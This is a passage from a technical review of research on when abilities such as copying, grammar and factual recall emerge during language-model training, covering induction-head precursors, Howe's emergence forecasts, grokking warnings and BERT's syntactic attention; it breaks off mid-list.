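*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives an order mathematically for a similar task, in which a two-layer network sees *N* pairs of items and labels and must give the label of one item. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways. In the experiments, only three of these mattered, one for each part of the circuit, and a network restricted to those three learned slightly faster. Reddy wrote the same three quantities by hand into a simplified model of the induction head.

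When the three quantities start at zero, they pass one half in a fixed order:

1. **Copying to the output**, after a time proportional to *N*. An untrained attention layer averages everything in the context, and that average contains the correct label, so copying it lowers the loss a little.
2. **Matching**, after a time proportional to *N*². An untrained first layer already passes on a faint trace of each label's item, and the second layer gradually learns to use it.
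3. **Attention to the previous token**, also after a time proportional to *N*². Once the other two parts work, the gradient on this one is strong and it forms quickly.

Since the circuit is complete only when all three have passed one half, copying has a fractional lead that approaches 1 as *N* grows. But behavioural tests can detect this lead, because learning to copy the average already reduces the loss. Similarly, the network in the experiment by Singh and colleagues was already choosing between the right two labels during its plateau. Matching might be the more useful precursor, but previous-token attention follows soon after it and has no lead in this model.

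Language models seem to follow a different order. Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into five stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the same stages for two-layer, attention-only models trained on the Pile, a large collection of text:

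| Stage | Main development |
|---|---|
| LM1, steps 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2, steps 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer sequences, some with gaps |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | Training converges |

The last stage is the least understood. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the original study identified it as distinct but did not determine its main developmental changes.

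The previous-token heads probably form earlier in language models because they are useful for other things. Predicting the last token of a common three-token phrase requires knowing both the current token and the one before it, so training can reward a previous-token head before any induction head exists. In the task that Muşat and colleagues studied, that information helps only as part of the complete circuit. If this explanation is right, the presence of a previous-token head does not by itself show that an induction head will follow.

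Hoogland and colleagues found what may be an even earlier sign. During LM2, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the model's activations. They say this came before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns, but they also report some increase in previous-token attention during the same stage, so it is clearer that the change came before induction heads than before previous-token heads. The researchers could compute this measure only in retrospect, because they had to know which heads would later form the circuit. The stage boundaries line up with changes in the local learning coefficient, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched these only after training and have not yet used them to predict a transition.

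Models often use simpler strategies during the plateaus before induction. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of symbols whose statistics the model had to infer from the context. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the model first used the frequencies of single symbols, then of pairs, then of triples, with a long plateau and a sudden drop in loss between strategies. When the next symbol depended only on the previous one, they found evidence that the single-symbol strategy may delay the pair-based one that replaces it. A behavioural test that distinguishes between the strategies could show which stage a model has reached without examining its internals.

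### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict the timing without any internal measurement. They trained language models with different batch sizes *B*, the number of sequences in each training step, and context sizes *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. They dated emergence to the point where the best head's prefix-matching score starts to climb, and fitted

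steps to emergence = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62).

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore probably specific to their training settings. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference, which fits their finding that models of very different sizes shared a window.

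Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because each count is a number of steps multiplied by the same *B* and *C*. The formula is still a useful baseline, because an internal precursor that predicts no better adds no information beyond the training settings.

The formula also assumes that the data favours induction. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred in a sequence and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. When tokens recurred less often, the same token had to follow more reliably for the heads to form.

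In these experiments, induction heads form in fewer training steps when contexts are longer, but Muşat and colleagues found that the time needed grows with the square of the context length. In their task, each sequence contains one question, so a longer context only adds wrong answers to search through. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so longer contexts give it more training signal per step and more repeated phrases. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for why another group found later emergence with longer contexts in a recall task.

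They also found that in a model with 125 million weights, the prefix-matching score rose shortly before the model's accuracy at completing repeated random sequences. But accuracy improves only when the correct token becomes the model's first choice. The correct token's average rank among all 50,257 tokens, a more sensitive behavioural metric, improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score, so the apparent lead over behaviour disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this problem with thresholded scores.

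In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has about 7 billion weights but uses only about a billion for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head once its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times a baseline. The first checkpoints with at least three such heads came at about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed, because the previous Pythia checkpoint was at 1.1 billion tokens and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion.

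Xu also measured how many directions a head's output used across 2,000 test sequences, a form of effective dimension. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the two measures changed at different times:

| Training tokens | Directions in use | Attention to the correct position, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
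| 6.29 billion | 48.0 | 171.8 |

If the threshold for the first measure is 10 directions, the measure crossed it between the first two rows, and the head became an induction head between the last two. The lead is therefore between 50% and 98% of the emergence time. Xu found a lead of one or two checkpoints for all ten induction heads examined across the three models.

However, the later event here is a change in attention, so the result shows that one internal measure changed before another, not that it changed before in-context learning appeared. The number of directions is also not specific to induction. When Xu ranked heads by this measure over the whole of training, many heads with other functions ranked above the induction heads. An observer could use the measure to tell that a head was becoming specialised, but not to identify its function.

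Tracing heads back from the finished model introduces a further bias, because the heads in the circuit change during training. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. A study that starts from the final heads will miss early heads like these, even though they may have been responsible for the ability when it first appeared.

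### More induction without more in-context learning

If induction heads drive in-context learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Training used the same amount of computation with and without the exercises.

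In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion weights, the exercises led to slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. But the models were no better at learning from examples in the prompt, either on standard benchmarks or on simple tasks such as capitalising a word. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better at the simple tasks. The exercises also made models of all three sizes worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because they replaced some natural training data.

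Sabry and Belz then deleted the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, and compared the effect on the simple tasks with deleting the same number of heads at random:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads deleted | Natural text, random heads deleted | With exercises, induction heads deleted | With exercises, random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
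| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while the exercises produce redundant ones. The table supports this only in part. At 0.5 billion weights, the difference between deleting induction heads and deleting random heads is larger with the exercises (14.1 points) than for natural text (10.4 points), which is evidence against the conclusion. A gain of 17% from deleting random heads also suggests that the measurements are noisy.

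The finding that more induction activity did not improve performance is more convincing, but mainly for the two smaller model sizes. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text had stronger early induction peaks, more heads with positive induction scores and better performance, as one would expect if induction heads help. The study also examined only finished models, so it does not show whether the exercises made induction heads form sooner in training.

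Part of the discrepancy with earlier work may come from different uses of the term "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues measured how much a long context helps with ordinary text, whereas Sabry and Belz tested whether models could learn a task from a few examples. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that attributes this second ability to a different set of attention heads. An early rise in induction scores could then be a reasonable sign that a model will benefit from longer contexts, but a poor sign that it will learn new tasks from examples.

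## Forecasting emergence times from a precursor, run by run

If previous-token heads form before induction heads, an observer could watch for the first during training and predict when the second will appear. Gunner Levi Howe tried this in 2026 on 118 small language-model runs, in a study separate from the experiment on grouping examples during grokking. Howe measured how early the signal from the previous-token head came, how far off the predicted time was, and how often the signal appeared in models that never acquired the predicted ability.

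### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers, trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. The ability being forecast was copying, which is what induction heads do. Howe counted it as having emerged once a model's copying advantage reached 2 nats, meaning its loss on a token is 2 nats lower when it can copy that token from earlier in the sequence. The model then gives the token about 7.4 (*e*²) times the probability it otherwise would. The alarm went off when the previous-token score, which measures how much attention a head pays to the position just before the current one, reached 0.10.

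Howe had also tried dating events by when a quantity reached half its maximum, but stopped after outliers twice distorted the result. The rule would not work during a run either, because nobody knows the maximum until the run is over.

Runs in which the alarm went off earlier almost always learned to copy earlier. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Howe compared the alarm with rules based only on the training loss. The best of these rules ranked the runs just as well, but its median lead was 50 steps.

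Two signals can have the same correlation and give very different amounts of warning because a rank correlation depends only on order. Here are three invented runs:

| Run | Previous-token alarm | Loss alarm | Copying emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,025 | 5,950 | 6,000 |
| B | 5,425 | 6,350 | 6,400 |
| C | 5,925 | 6,850 | 6,900 |

Both alarms put the runs in the right order, so both have a rank correlation of 1, although one goes off 975 steps before the event and the other 50 steps before. An alarm that always went off 50 steps after the event would also score 1. Howe originally planned to judge signals by rank correlation alone, but found that this rewarded signals that only detect an event as it happens. Howe now argues that anyone who reports a correlation should also report the lead.

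A correlation of 0.977 is impressive for runs with identical settings. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to batch size and context size would predict the same emergence time for all 30 runs, so the previous-token head must carry information that the settings do not. That information may not be specific to induction. Some seeds may learn everything a little faster, in which case many early milestones would predict when copying emerges. A good control would be an unrelated milestone that occurs at about the same time as the alarm.

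There may also not have been much variation to predict. Howe set a minimum for the spread between seeds before running the experiment, and the runs only just exceeded it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) retrained ten grokking configurations with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean and at most 18%. If the step at which copying emerged had a standard deviation of 8% around a mean of 6,300, always predicting the mean would usually be accurate to within about 500 steps. But calculating that mean requires earlier runs with the same settings, and a precursor's practical value lies in settings that nobody has tried.

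### Intervals and blind tests

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by adding a typical gap to the alarm time and putting an interval around the result. The width of the interval was set by conformal prediction, which uses the rule's errors on earlier runs. The intervals contained the true emergence time in all 15 held-out runs. This is encouraging, but 15 runs give only a rough estimate of how often the intervals are right, because a rule whose intervals contained the true time in only 82% of runs would still get 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty.

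Howe then froze the rule, published it in a code repository, and trained new models under two configurations not used to fit it. The predicted intervals contained the actual emergence time in 10 of 10 runs under one configuration and 9 of 10 under the other. Few other precursors in this literature have been tested this way.

The 30 models all learned to copy, so they could not be used to test for false alarms. Howe therefore trained models that could never acquire induction, either by removing the part of the training signal that rewards it or by changing the architecture so that the circuit could not form. The final version of the alarm did not go off in any of 33 such runs. If the actual false-alarm rate were 9%, this result would occur about one time in twenty. The rate is therefore probably low, but the experiment cannot show that it is zero.

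### From a fixed gap to a fixed fraction

A rule that always adds 975 steps passed the first two blind tests, but these were easier than they looked because their configurations happened to leave the overall pace of training about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and emergence grew 2.27-fold, and when Howe halved the batch size, it grew 2.35-fold. The rule would fail badly under either change.

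Howe then looked for a rule that would hold at any pace. Across 80 runs, which covered two kinds of artificial language and a threefold range of emergence times, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the emergence time. In half of the runs the fraction was between 0.825 and 0.865, and the extremes were 0.739 and 0.898. Turning the fraction over gives the forecast:

emergence time ≈ alarm time / 0.843 ≈ 1.19 × alarm time,

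with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. Those limits are close to 1/0.898 and 1/0.739, so the range covers essentially everything Howe had seen.

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500. The central estimate is 1.19 × 5,500, or about step 6,550, with a range of about 6,100 to 7,480. If this run behaves like the middle half of the 80 runs, copying will emerge between about 6,360 and 6,670. The old rule gives 6,475, which is close to the central estimate. But if training is slower and the alarm goes off at step 12,000, the old rule gives 12,975 and the new one gives 14,280.

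Howe found the fraction by looking back over finished runs, so it needed a separate blind test. Howe fixed the range in advance and trained five models at a new learning rate. In all five, the capability emerged within the range, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time, so the central estimate was never off by more than about 3%. With only five runs, a range that covered just 55% of cases would still contain all of them one time in twenty, although the small errors are better evidence than the number of hits.

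A constant fraction is roughly what we would expect if a lower learning rate only slows training down, delaying the alarm and the ability by the same factor. Howe does not know why the fraction should be near 0.84, but hypothesizes that the induction circuit has to compete with other learnable patterns for the gradient. The batch-size result is more surprising. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that halving the batch size delays induction heads by only about 29% in steps. If the fraction stayed the same in Howe's runs, emergence came more than twice as late. The formula comes mostly from models trained on natural text and evidently does not carry over to Howe's artificial languages, which is some reason to want a signal from the run itself.

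It is too early to conclude that the alarm always comes at a fixed fraction of the emergence time. For the defect measure in grokking, which compares the results of taking two training steps in either order, Xu found that the lead grows faster than the emergence time. The lead was proportional to the emergence time raised to the power 1.13 for bracket nesting and 1.27 for modular arithmetic. With an exponent of 1.27, a tenfold increase in emergence time gives nearly nineteen times as much warning. Over the threefold range that Howe studied, an exponent of 1.18 would move the alarm only from 0.84 to about 0.81 of the emergence time, well within the scatter between runs. Distinguishing a fixed fraction from a power law would require runs that differ much more in length.

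### When the precursor forms for another reason

Previous-token heads also help models complete common phrases, so one can form in a model that will not develop an induction circuit. Howe designed a second artificial language to exploit this weakness, in which knowing the previous token directly improves predictions whether or not the model ever learns to copy.

Howe trained ten models on this language under conditions that made induction impossible, and the previous-token alarm still went off in all ten. Howe had predicted this failure, but had also wrongly predicted that a simpler language, where each token depends only on the one before, would cause false alarms. A previous-token head doesn't help a model predict a language with too little structure, while too much structure can delay induction beyond the end of training.

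These ten runs matter more for the general question than the thirty successful ones because they show that a previous-token head is not sufficient for induction. They also show that the head's value as a warning depends on what else it is useful for in the training data. In the first language it was useful mainly as part of the induction circuit, so its appearance meant that induction would follow. Natural text, like the second language, is full of common phrases.

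Howe's fix was to require two signals at the same evaluation, one from the previous-token head and a graded one from the model's behaviour. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in either language, and in the second language it put the emergence times in exactly the right order. Howe reports that each signal alone gives false alarms under some conditions.

But the repair weakens the claim that the internal change comes before any change in behaviour. If the alarm requires a behavioural signal, the model's outputs must already be improving when it goes off. The alarm then precedes only the 2-nat threshold, at which copying is already strong. With a threshold a tenth as high, the measured lead would be much shorter, and perhaps zero. This matters little for forecasting, because people usually want to know when an ability will become strong, but it matters a good deal for the question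 of whether a model's internals reveal something that its outputs do not.

### The failures on grokking

Howe also tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs that used interventions like those in Howe's experiment on representations, such as contrastive training and limits on weight size. The attempt mostly failed. No rule could detect the runs that would generalise while keeping false alarms at 5%, because some runs that never generalised gave stronger signals than the ones that did. Thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on another. An indicator that needed no labels had looked promising, but retesting showed that it responded to Howe's intervention, not to the approach of grokking.

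In one part of the grokking work, Howe had only one non-generalising run for setting the false-alarm limit. The fitting procedure found a threshold that satisfied that run but was otherwise meaningless, and Howe afterwards required a minimum number of non-generalising runs.

Howe's summary still describes emergence in grokking systems as forecastable for individual runs. That could be true of the timing in runs that generalise, but an observer in the middle of a plateau does not know whether the run will generalise.

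Howe also goes too far in writing that earlier work never scored early-warning signals as forecasts. Wang and colleagues had reported both the lead and the false-alarm rate for a signal from a network's outputs. Their signal was also better at ranking runs than at giving warnings. When a run that grokked was compared with one that did not, the signal was higher in the run that grokked about 93% of the time. But the warning rule they chose gave false alarms in half of the runs that did not grok, and the 95% interval for its median lead ran from 142 to 2,426 steps. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to a quarter of those runs but caught only two of the five that grokked.

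A forecast with a stated error also existed. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's activations spread their variance over the available directions:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *d*,

where *d* is the number of directions and *p*ₖ is the share of the variance along direction *k*. *H* is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when a single direction has all of it. In transformers learning modular arithmetic, *H* fell below about 0.61 in each of ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. They also fitted a curve that converts the current value of *H* into the number of steps remaining. Its forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with an average error of 4.1%.

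The margin of error is wide for such a long lead, at plus or minus 6,000 steps, so a forecast that a network will grok in 12,000 steps means between 6,000 and 18,000. In multilayer perceptrons, *H* also collapsed without any grokking. The same problem caused Howe's grokking forecasts to fail, and the second artificial language was designed to reproduce it.

### Checkpoints of public models

Howe found the same order in released checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families of language models, where the previous-token signal came before copying. The clearest case is an OLMo-2 model that, after 1 billion training tokens, already had the precursor but could not yet copy. One such checkpoint is enough to establish the order, but not how long before copying the precursor appeared.

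In the Pythia models, the precursor appeared earlier than Howe had predicted, and the loss, a rival signal, performed better than predicted. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, later lost its induction ability, so the first time a score crosses a threshold is not always when an ability emerges for good.

The released checkpoints are too far apart to test the 0.84 rule. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every multiple of 1,000. In Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, no head qualified as an induction head at step 512, but by step 1,000 at least one head's attention to the correct position was 125 times the baseline. If induction formed at step 900, the rule would put the previous-token alarm at about step 760, which is also between steps 512 and 1,000. Even if the precursor is first visible at step 512, the emergence time could be anything from just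 over 1 to almost 4 times the alarm time.

For the original OLMo, Aoyama and colleagues expected induction heads to have formed before even the earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. They may have been too pessimistic, since Xu found no head above the threshold until about 10 billion tokens in a later OLMo model with 1 billion weights. Either the timing differs between models in ways that a formula based on batch and context size does not capture, or the two ways of detecting an induction head give different results.

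Xu's comparison is the nearest thing to an independent check on the order, and at first sight it contradicts Howe. Xu recorded when each model had at least 30 previous-token heads and when it had at least three induction heads:

| Model | Three induction heads | Thirty previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion |
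| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The two milestones in the table are not comparable. An induction circuit can work with one previous-token head, but the table shows when attention to the previous token became widespread, and 30 heads are nearly a quarter of all the attention heads in Pythia 1B. In OLMo, the previous-token heads seem to come long after induction, but the first one could have formed much earlier than the table shows. The ties in Pythia and OLMoE don't show the order either, because Xu had too few early checkpoints to separate the two milestones.

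### What a larger forecast would need

There does not yet seem to be an independent replication of Howe's forecasts. One person ran the whole study on a single consumer graphics card, and the predictions were registered in advance as dated entries in Howe's public repository, not with a third party. However, Howe lists the failed predictions alongside the successful ones, including four failures that Howe had said in advance would be grounds for abandoning a claim. The forecasts concern one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages.

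Howe names two obstacles to using the method on the largest models. Researchers already understood a precursor of induction, but they don't have one they understand for most abilities that people worry about. A company also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no earlier runs from which to estimate the fraction and no comparison run in which the ability could not form. Howe's most practical suggestion is to train a library of runs in which the ability is blocked, at whatever scale is affordable, and to include some where the precursor is useful for another purpose, because the original alarm failed on those runs.

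## Attention patterns that form before grammar and factual recall

Like copying, grammar and factual recall have recognisable attention patterns behind them. Models that judge grammar well tend to have heads that link words to their grammatical partners, and models that recall facts about a person have heads that attend back to the person's name. Researchers have altered both patterns during training, which gives better evidence about causes than timing does.

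### Scoring attention against a parse tree

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model. Such a model is trained to predict hidden words in a passage (15% of the words in this case) from the context on both sides.

A parse tree describes a sentence by giving every word except the main one a parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "birds" and "nests" is "build". Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in one such relation, for example by linking adjectives to their nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and score it in three steps:

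1. For each word and each head, find the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. This is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each kind of relation, such as adjective to noun, keep the head that guesses right most often.
3. Count the share of all words whose parent the chosen head identifies correctly.

The result is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), computed on 1,000 newspaper documents. The scoring favours the model because it uses the correct parse to choose which attention head to check for each word. Like a linear probe, it does not show whether the rest of the model uses the information.

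They tested grammar with BLiMP, the benchmark of paired sentences from which Muckatira and colleagues took their five phenomena. In one pair, a plural subject is followed by "respect themselves" in one sentence and "respect himself" in the other. Choosing the grammatical sentence at random would give 50% accuracy. To score a sentence with BERT, the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

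### Structure first, then grammar

BERT's loss dropped steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three seeds. UAS jumped early in the drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop. Chen and colleagues mark both onsets on each seed's learning curve but give no step counts. Since both fall within the drop, UAS jumped at most about 10,000 steps before BLiMP accuracy began to rise, or a third of the emergence time. The jump came at a consistent time across seeds, but UAS was steadier afterwards in some seeds than in others. Five public replications of BERT also acquired both the structure and the grammar within 20,000 steps, but their checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

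The researchers date an onset to the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is UAS or BLiMP accuracy. This is where the curve bends upwards most sharply, so it marks the start of a rise and not the crossing of a threshold. It also depends on a measurement taken Δ steps later. With a Δ of 5,000, someone watching the run could confirm the structure's onset only 5,000 steps after it happened, when at least half of the lead would be gone.

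Neither jump comes from a strict scoring rule, since both remained when Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence. But the attention structure formed before only the improvement in grammar, not the other changes in behaviour. As UAS jumped, BERT's loss fell, and so did its errors on most of a set of other language tasks, measured after brief retraining. Someone who saw only the model's outputs would have known that something important was happening, but probably not that grammar would improve next.

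The intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations, an estimate of how many independent ways they vary, fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared. It then rose until the model's grammar began to improve, and fell again.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To find out whether grammar depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(*i*, *j*),

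where the sum runs over all pairs of words linked in the parse tree. γ(*i*, *j*) is the strongest attention that any head pays from word *i* to word *j*, plus the strongest from *j* to *i*. A positive λ penalises such attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
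|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Models with suppressed structure had no clear jump in either UAS or BLiMP, and ended up worse at grammar than ordinary BERT. They were also worse in general, typically giving a hidden word about 78% of the probability that ordinary BERT gave it at step 100,000 (*e*^−0.25). This general weakness is unlikely to be the only reason they were worse at grammar, because models with promoted structure gave hidden words only about 54% of the ordinary probability and still did as well as ordinary BERT on grammar.

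The structure seems necessary for the sudden improvement and for some grammatical abilities, but the suppressed models learned others without it. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is necessary for grammatical ability to develop is therefore a little too strong. The suppressed models scored 17 points above chance (50%) at step 100,000, compared with 24 for ordinary BERT, and 12 points above chance at step 300,000, compared with 25. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 13-point gap at step 300,000 has a standard error of about 7 points.

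The timing evidence is better. When the researchers made the structure form earlier or later, BLiMP scores still rose after it formed, which is hard to explain if the two merely happen at similar times. In the promoted models, grammar began to improve before UAS levelled off, so a certain amount of structure may be enough to start the improvement. Judging by the final scores, more structure than that added little.

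While the penalty suppressed syntactic attention, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning to use words from all over the passage, with less regard for distance or grammar. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before this drop, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower at step 100,000, but this benefit had vanished by step 300,000. When they lifted the penalty during the drop, the models did worse than with any other timing, and after longer suppression the jump in UAS never came. Syntactic attention therefore competes with another way of predicting words.

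### What the penalty might really remove

Grammatically linked words are usually close together, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to other nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models attended much less to the nearest words. Perhaps models need local context for grammar, and syntactic attention is one sign that they have learned to use it. Penalising attention between equally close but unrelated words would help to separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty may affect both the structure and something closely associated with it.

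They also compared 25 finished BERT models and found no relation between UAS and BLiMP. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that more syntactic attention means better grammar, because the finished models varied little in UAS (about 0.38 to 0.46) and even less in BLiMP score. They report an R² of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, but an ordinary fitted line cannot have a negative R² on its own data. Both figures are about what one would get by using each model's BLiMP score or loss as a direct prediction of its UAS, which does not test for a correlation. Their scatter plots are better evidence, and they show no trend.

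Tests on finished models do not settle the matter either. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that syntactic information remains available through other parts of a model after researchers disrupt the heads most closely tied to subjects and verbs. Those heads may still have mattered during training. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that removing a structure that has lost its purpose can damage a network if the two are too entangled.

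### Grammar in left-to-right models

BERT reads in both directions, but most current language models predict each token only from earlier ones. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for the same sequence in models of the second kind in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. In Pythia, UAS jumped at about 512 million training tokens, and BLiMP scores rose sharply right afterwards. The order was less clear in two-layer models they trained themselves. Their grammar improved from about 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million while the structure was forming, and then improved again, so some grammar evidently came before the structure.

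They also repeated the suppression experiment on the two-layer models, with λ at 0.001 and 0.01. UAS rose briefly and then fell towards zero under the weaker penalty, and never rose much under the stronger one. From the point when the structure would normally have formed, BLiMP scores were highest with no penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This is a useful replication in a different kind of model, but the worry about nearby words applies here too.

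How long attention patterns form before grammar depends on which part of grammar is tested. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences such as "the key to the cabinet is", where the verb has to agree with "key" and not with the nearer noun. Each sentence had a singular and a plural version, and a model had to get both right for the pair to count. In Pythia, 512 million tokens corresponds to step 256. Through step 512, every model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject and got fewer than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of ten models with 410 million weights was 96.9%.

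Together, the two studies suggest that syntactic attention formed before this ability, with a lead of at least half the emergence time. But UAS combines all kinds of syntactic relations. Heads that link "the" to its noun could raise the score well before any head links a verb to a distant subject, so UAS may not be the right precursor for this ability.

Muckatira and colleagues followed attention for individual grammatical contrasts, measuring how much the word that must agree attends to the word that determines its form. This attention increased most in a few heads, which differed between contrasts. These heads were in an early layer for determiners and nouns ("this sketch") and in later layers for subjects and verbs. The increases, like the other internal changes in these models, did not clearly come before generalisation.

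### Circuits that change after the ability has appeared

Yao and colleagues found that the agreement circuit kept changing after step 2,000, while accuracy stayed roughly level. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, two heads in the last layer at first carried nearly all the information about the subject's number. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

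The number of neurons involved changed as well. The researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject's position that met two conditions. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in activations from the sentence with the other subject (singular for plural, or the reverse) had to shift the preference at least halfway. In the billion-weight model, the smallest group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The circuits tended to shrink across the models, but in two of the smaller models they grew much larger again after sudden spikes in training loss.

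As with Xu's induction heads, working backwards from the finished circuit would therefore give a misleading estimate of the timing. Someone who analysed the final billion-weight model would find the head that became dominant by step 18,000, and might conclude that the structure formed some 16,000 steps after the ability.

### Facts about invented people

Factual recall is easier to study in artificial data, because researchers can control which facts appear and how often. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. The researchers trained the model on a person's facts in 20 of them, in random order, and tested it on the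 other five. To predict the university in a new sentence, the model therefore had to have learned the fact and not just the wording.

Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million weights, excluding token embeddings. It trained for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies per step, so with 64,000 people, each person appeared about 32 times.

A model that knows the general distribution of facts but nothing about any individual has a predictable loss. There were 200 possible universities, for instance, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. The average over all six attributes is about 6.8. Training went through three phases relative to this baseline:

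1. The loss fell quickly to the baseline as the model learned which kinds of answer go with which kinds of sentence.
2. The loss stayed there, with almost no answers right.
3. The loss fell below the baseline as the model learned facts about individuals.

The loss is continuous, so the plateau in the second phase is not an artefact of scoring. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so before the model began to recall facts, each person had to appear roughly the same number of times however many people there were.

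### Training with borrowed attention

Earlier research on trained language models suggests that they recall facts about people in three steps. An attention head in the first layer combines the parts of a person's name at the name's last token. The components that process each position separately then retrieve stored facts about that person. Finally, a late attention layer carries the relevant fact to the position where the model has to output it.

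Zucchet and colleagues argue that the last of these links delays the others. When the model predicts the wrong university, training sends corrections back to earlier positions partly in proportion to the attention each received. If the model attends to "studied at" instead of the name, most of the correction goes to tokens that cannot identify the person, so the model can hardly store a fact under a name until it attends to that name.

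They tested this with an experiment they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Restart training from the same initial weights.
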